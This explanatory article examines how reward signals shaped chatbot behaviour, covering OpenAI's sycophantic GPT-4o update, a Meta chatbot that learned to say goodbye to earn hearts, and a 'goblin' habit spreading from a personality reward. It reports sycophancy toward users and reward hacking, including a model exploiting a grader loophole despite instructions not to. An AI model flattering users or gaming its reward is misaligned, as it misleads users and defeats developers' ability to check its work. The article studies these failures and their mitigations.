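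Han and colleagues published what OpenAI did not, the weights and the effects of changing them. They trained a reward model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. The team then trained three versions of a chatbot with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

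| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot, which was rewarded for predicted hearts, learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When predicted hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye in every message. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, much as Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

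The Meta team also used the predicted number of hearts both as a reward and as a proposed check on new models before release, and counted real hearts in the live trial. The evidence for the release check comes from ten earlier models, for which predicted and actual hearts had a correlation of 0.95. None of those models had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show how well the check works on one that has been. Han and colleagues warn against using the check without separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

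User feedback also helped OpenAI discover its mistake. People in the A/B tests had liked the update, but after the full release many others complained about the flattery, and within two days OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. The reactions may have differed because praise that is pleasant in one answer can become tiresome or suspicious when every answer contains it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

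### Do people prefer flattery?

In its explanation, OpenAI assumes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had reported a similar pattern in the comparisons used for RLHF, where matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker and less uniform preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human judgments. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

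The exceptions matter more for ChatGPT. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers in their own conversations. It was −2.3 in Community Alignment, a collection designed to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena is closer to ChatGPT's rating buttons because the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does both.

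Replacing users with an AI judge would not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the rubrics emphasised these values than when they played them down. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

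Some sycophancy may also arise before reinforcement learning begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through training. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation, the largest increase generally came when the models learned to imitate example answers. On a test with mathematical and medical questions, training on preferences reduced sycophancy in two families and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in the third. These experiments did not use thumbs-up ratings from a live product, so they neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's explanation of the April update.

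### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some users volunteer to try models early, and to announce even subtle updates.

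OpenAI was less specific about its plan for the reward, saying only that it would revise how it used feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed its use of feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but did not explain how. The company also said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH had done well on daily return too, so that measure would not have exposed the flattery.

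Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had tests for sycophancy before the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

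Restoring the earlier version did not remove the problem either. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one of those updates was the March version that OpenAI had restored. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

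Some critics suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Lambert disagrees and attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation. He also credits OpenAI with publishing a Model Spec, which gave outsiders a stated goal to judge the update against.

### What remains unpublished

In its accounts of the incident, OpenAI does not give the weights of its reward signals, identify the primary signal or explain how it turned ratings into a reward. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings. OpenAI also gives no figures from the A/B tests. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

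The separate effect of each change is also unknown. In its 2 May account, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change may have contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, said that the original prompt had unintended effects, and OpenAI says that changing it on Sunday night reduced much of the harm.

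OpenAI could test these explanations by retraining the model without the ratings reward, then without each of the other changes, and measuring each version's sycophancy with the same system prompt. It has not published such a comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether a smaller weight on users' ratings would have prevented the problem.

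## The personality reward that spread through OpenAI's models

A year after the sycophantic update, which OpenAI partly blamed on its thumbs-up reward, the company traced another unwanted habit to a reward. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026), the habit grew out of a reward meant only for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, but it also appeared in answers without that personality.

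A personality is a style that users can select in ChatGPT's settings. According to OpenAI's help page *Customizing your ChatGPT personality*, it guides how ChatGPT communicates but doesn't affect its abilities or safety rules. Selecting the Nerdy personality added a system prompt that told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". During training, OpenAI also rewarded answers that suited this personality, but only when the model was given the Nerdy prompt.

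### Counting goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

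Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and some users complained of goblins in almost every conversation, as Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports. This time, staff compared the personalities and found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from other personalities. Still, a third of the mentions came from conversations where the user hadn't chosen Nerdy.

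The prompt's instruction to use playful language might alone explain the concentration. To find out whether training had contributed, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The Nerdy reward gave the answers with these words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the score, that figure would be about half.

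Staff then tracked the mentions throughout training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

The rise was much less even in the models that users received. According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two finished models that differed in more than one reward, while OpenAI's other comparison follows a model through training. The near-equal proportions may therefore hold for that training but not for the whole change between releases.

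### How the habit could leave the Nerdy prompt

When answers that mention goblins score slightly higher under the Nerdy prompt, training makes those answers more likely. It does this by changing parameters that the model also uses under every other prompt, just as an auxiliary loss changes parameters that the main task also uses.

A simplified example shows why restricting the reward to one prompt doesn't keep the habit there. Suppose the model has a general tendency to mention goblins, and the Nerdy prompt multiplies it. Training can quadruple the Nerdy rate in several ways:

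| What training changes | General tendency | Nerdy multiplier | Goblin rate with Nerdy | Goblin rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Only the multiplier | 0.01% | 400 | 4% | 0.01% |
| Both | 0.02% | 200 | 4% | 0.02% |
| Only the general tendency | 0.04% | 100 | 4% | 0.04% |

The last three rows earn the same Nerdy reward because that reward never scores an answer written without the prompt. OpenAI's designers applied the reward only to answers written with the prompt, and assumed its effects would appear only there. But not rewarding goblins in other answers did nothing to discourage them. Keeping those answers unchanged would have required a separate signal that measured them.

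OpenAI's finding of nearly equal proportions resembles the last row, where the Nerdy rate rises by three percentage points and the other rate by only 0.03. The finding is therefore compatible with very different rates.

The reward also favoured creatures more than its designers realised. Correcting this would not have solved the problem of scope, because even a reward that measured playfulness perfectly could have made the model more playful with users who wanted a plain answer.

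### Answers that become training data

The habit had a second way to spread. OpenAI reuses some of the answers its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
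4. Some of those answers become fine-tuning examples.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word still more readily.

After the fourth step, the habit no longer depends on the Nerdy reward. A model trained to imitate an answer learns the goblin metaphor along with the content, even if nobody scores the metaphor. An ordinary quality check might not remove the answer, because one odd metaphor does little harm to a good explanation.

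When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. In a release note copied on the product-support site Devicebase, it said it was doing so to simplify the options and improve response quality, and that users would move to the default personality. Retiring Nerdy removed the prompt that produced most of the goblins, but it could not change what the models had already learned or remove goblins from the next model's training data.

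GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality, but goblin and gremlin mentions rose again from GPT-5.4. Employees testing it in Codex noticed at once. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo notes that this instruction appeared twice in the published prompt. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from the data.

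### When a habit stays with its prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far such habits spread. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins. They trained each combination of model and behaviour separately under 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one under other prompts as well.

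One of the 15 prompts repeated the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After goblin training under that prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under it than the average under other prompts, so the habit mostly stayed under the prompt where the model learned it. The habit spread much further after training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Llama trained this way mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts.

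Zhao and colleagues suggest that training under a prompt changes behaviour more widely if the prompt puts the model in a state close to its default. To measure closeness, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity without a system prompt. The greater the difference, the more the behaviour was limited to the prompt used in training. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

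On this evidence, a Nerdy prompt ought to have contained the habit fairly well. But a model's earlier training also mattered. The next table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three training prompts:

| Goblin training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under one specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
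| With no system prompt, then under one specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the first row, "the training prompt" is the prompt used in the other two rows. The first stage alone accounts for much of the 68.0%. But the second stage raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 points, while the same training on a fresh model left that rate at 0.4%. If goblins had already entered OpenAI's general fine-tuning data, later training under the Nerdy prompt could have spread them in a similar way. This is only an analogy, because the models in this experiment learned by imitating answers full of goblins, not from a reward.

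In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems under a prompt with the instruction to write correct code. Because of a loophole, the grader accepted any answer in which the model supplied its own test function, as long as that function ran without an error. The untrained model never exploited this loophole. After training, it did so in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt with the instruction not to engage in reward hacking.

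That result is a reason to doubt how well an instruction like the one in Codex can suppress a trained habit. Instructions can still help, though. When the team trained a model to accept every harmful request and then instructed it to refuse them, its acceptance rate fell from 100% to 26.2%. Before that training, the model had accepted none.

### Holding the default answers in place

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the missing signal. While the model trained under one prompt, they penalised it for changing the answers it gives with no system prompt. This is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, applied to the context the designer wants to protect. With it, Llama's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.0%.

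In the programming experiment, the penalty reduced reward hacking to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, including the training prompt. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% without the penalty and 38.0% before training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the hacking, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

When the model learned from examples, the penalty confined goblins to the training prompt, but in reinforcement learning it prevented the rewarded behaviour from developing even there. That would be a drawback for a personality, which is meant to appear under its training prompt. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn a wanted style from a reward under the same penalty.

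### When designers want the effect to spread

Engineers often rely on training in one context to improve behaviour in others. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how computer environments respond to an agent's actions. In one experiment, the model's reinforcement learning used only command-line tasks. Its score on those tasks rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 in search and from 53.5 to 58.5 in calls to external tools.

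OpenAI has tried to spread good conduct in the same way, by rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien repeated the idea with openly available materials. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, and the traits improved in subject areas the training had not covered. Results on other models were much weaker, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

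A habit may spread to a new context only if the model already has some familiarity with it. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended reasoning skills to a new context only if the model had seen that context in its original training, though exposure of about 1% was enough. A commercial chatbot has seen nearly every kind of conversation, so this condition would seldom stop a habit from spreading.

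### Preferences that nobody wrote down

OpenAI could search for goblins because they appeared in the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) studied a preference that doesn't appear in the text. A small model wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model that had been made to favor a particular animal scored them. The small model was never shown the animal's name. In a parallel run, the judge favored a different animal.

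After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared the two runs to see whether each model had moved towards its own judge's favourite. They found a reliable shift in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and animal pair. The shifts were small, which they illustrate with a difference of about 7% between the runs in the relative likelihood of the two animals' names. A word filter could not have caught this preference in the training answers, because neither name appeared in them.

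Even a visible habit may not affect the total reward. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model that wrote software tools earned high rewards at training steps 3 to 5 for code with several helper functions. At step 6, it wrote elaborate helpers but gave the tool a name that matched none of its functions. The fault barely showed in the reward curve but was visible in a separate count of mismatched names. The goblins were likewise discovered through complaints and a word count rather than a falling test score.

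### How much the reward explains

OpenAI's audit is good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured answers with creatures in them. It does not show whether the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself, because an answer with a goblin may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would test this. The distinction hardly matters for the model's training, since the goblin answers scored higher either way. The size of the advantage would matter, but OpenAI gives only the share of datasets in which goblin answers had one.

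The evidence for the spread is more indirect. Mentions rose over the same period both with and without the Nerdy prompt, as they would if the reward's effect had carried over, but another change in training could also have raised both. OpenAI reports no training run without the Nerdy reward for comparison, and writes only that the evidence taken together "suggests" transfer.

The fall in goblin mentions after mid-March adds little evidence about what caused the habit. The Nerdy personality had produced two-thirds of the mentions, so moving its users to a personality with an average goblin rate would have cut the total by about two-thirds, whatever the cause.

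The habit of mentioning creatures persisted in GPT-5.5 without the Nerdy personality, but the cause is unclear. The model learned from examples that mentioned creatures, and its training began while the Nerdy reward was still in use. Measuring how much each contributed would take four training runs, one for each combination of using or removing the reward and keeping or filtering out those examples.

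OpenAI also describes the growth in relative terms and does not give the share of answers that mentioned a goblin. A rise of 175% could mean an increase from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11.

It is also unclear whether the reward started the habit. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year before the explanation appeared. OpenAI does not say when it introduced the Nerdy reward. If the goblins came first, the reward strengthened a habit the models already had.
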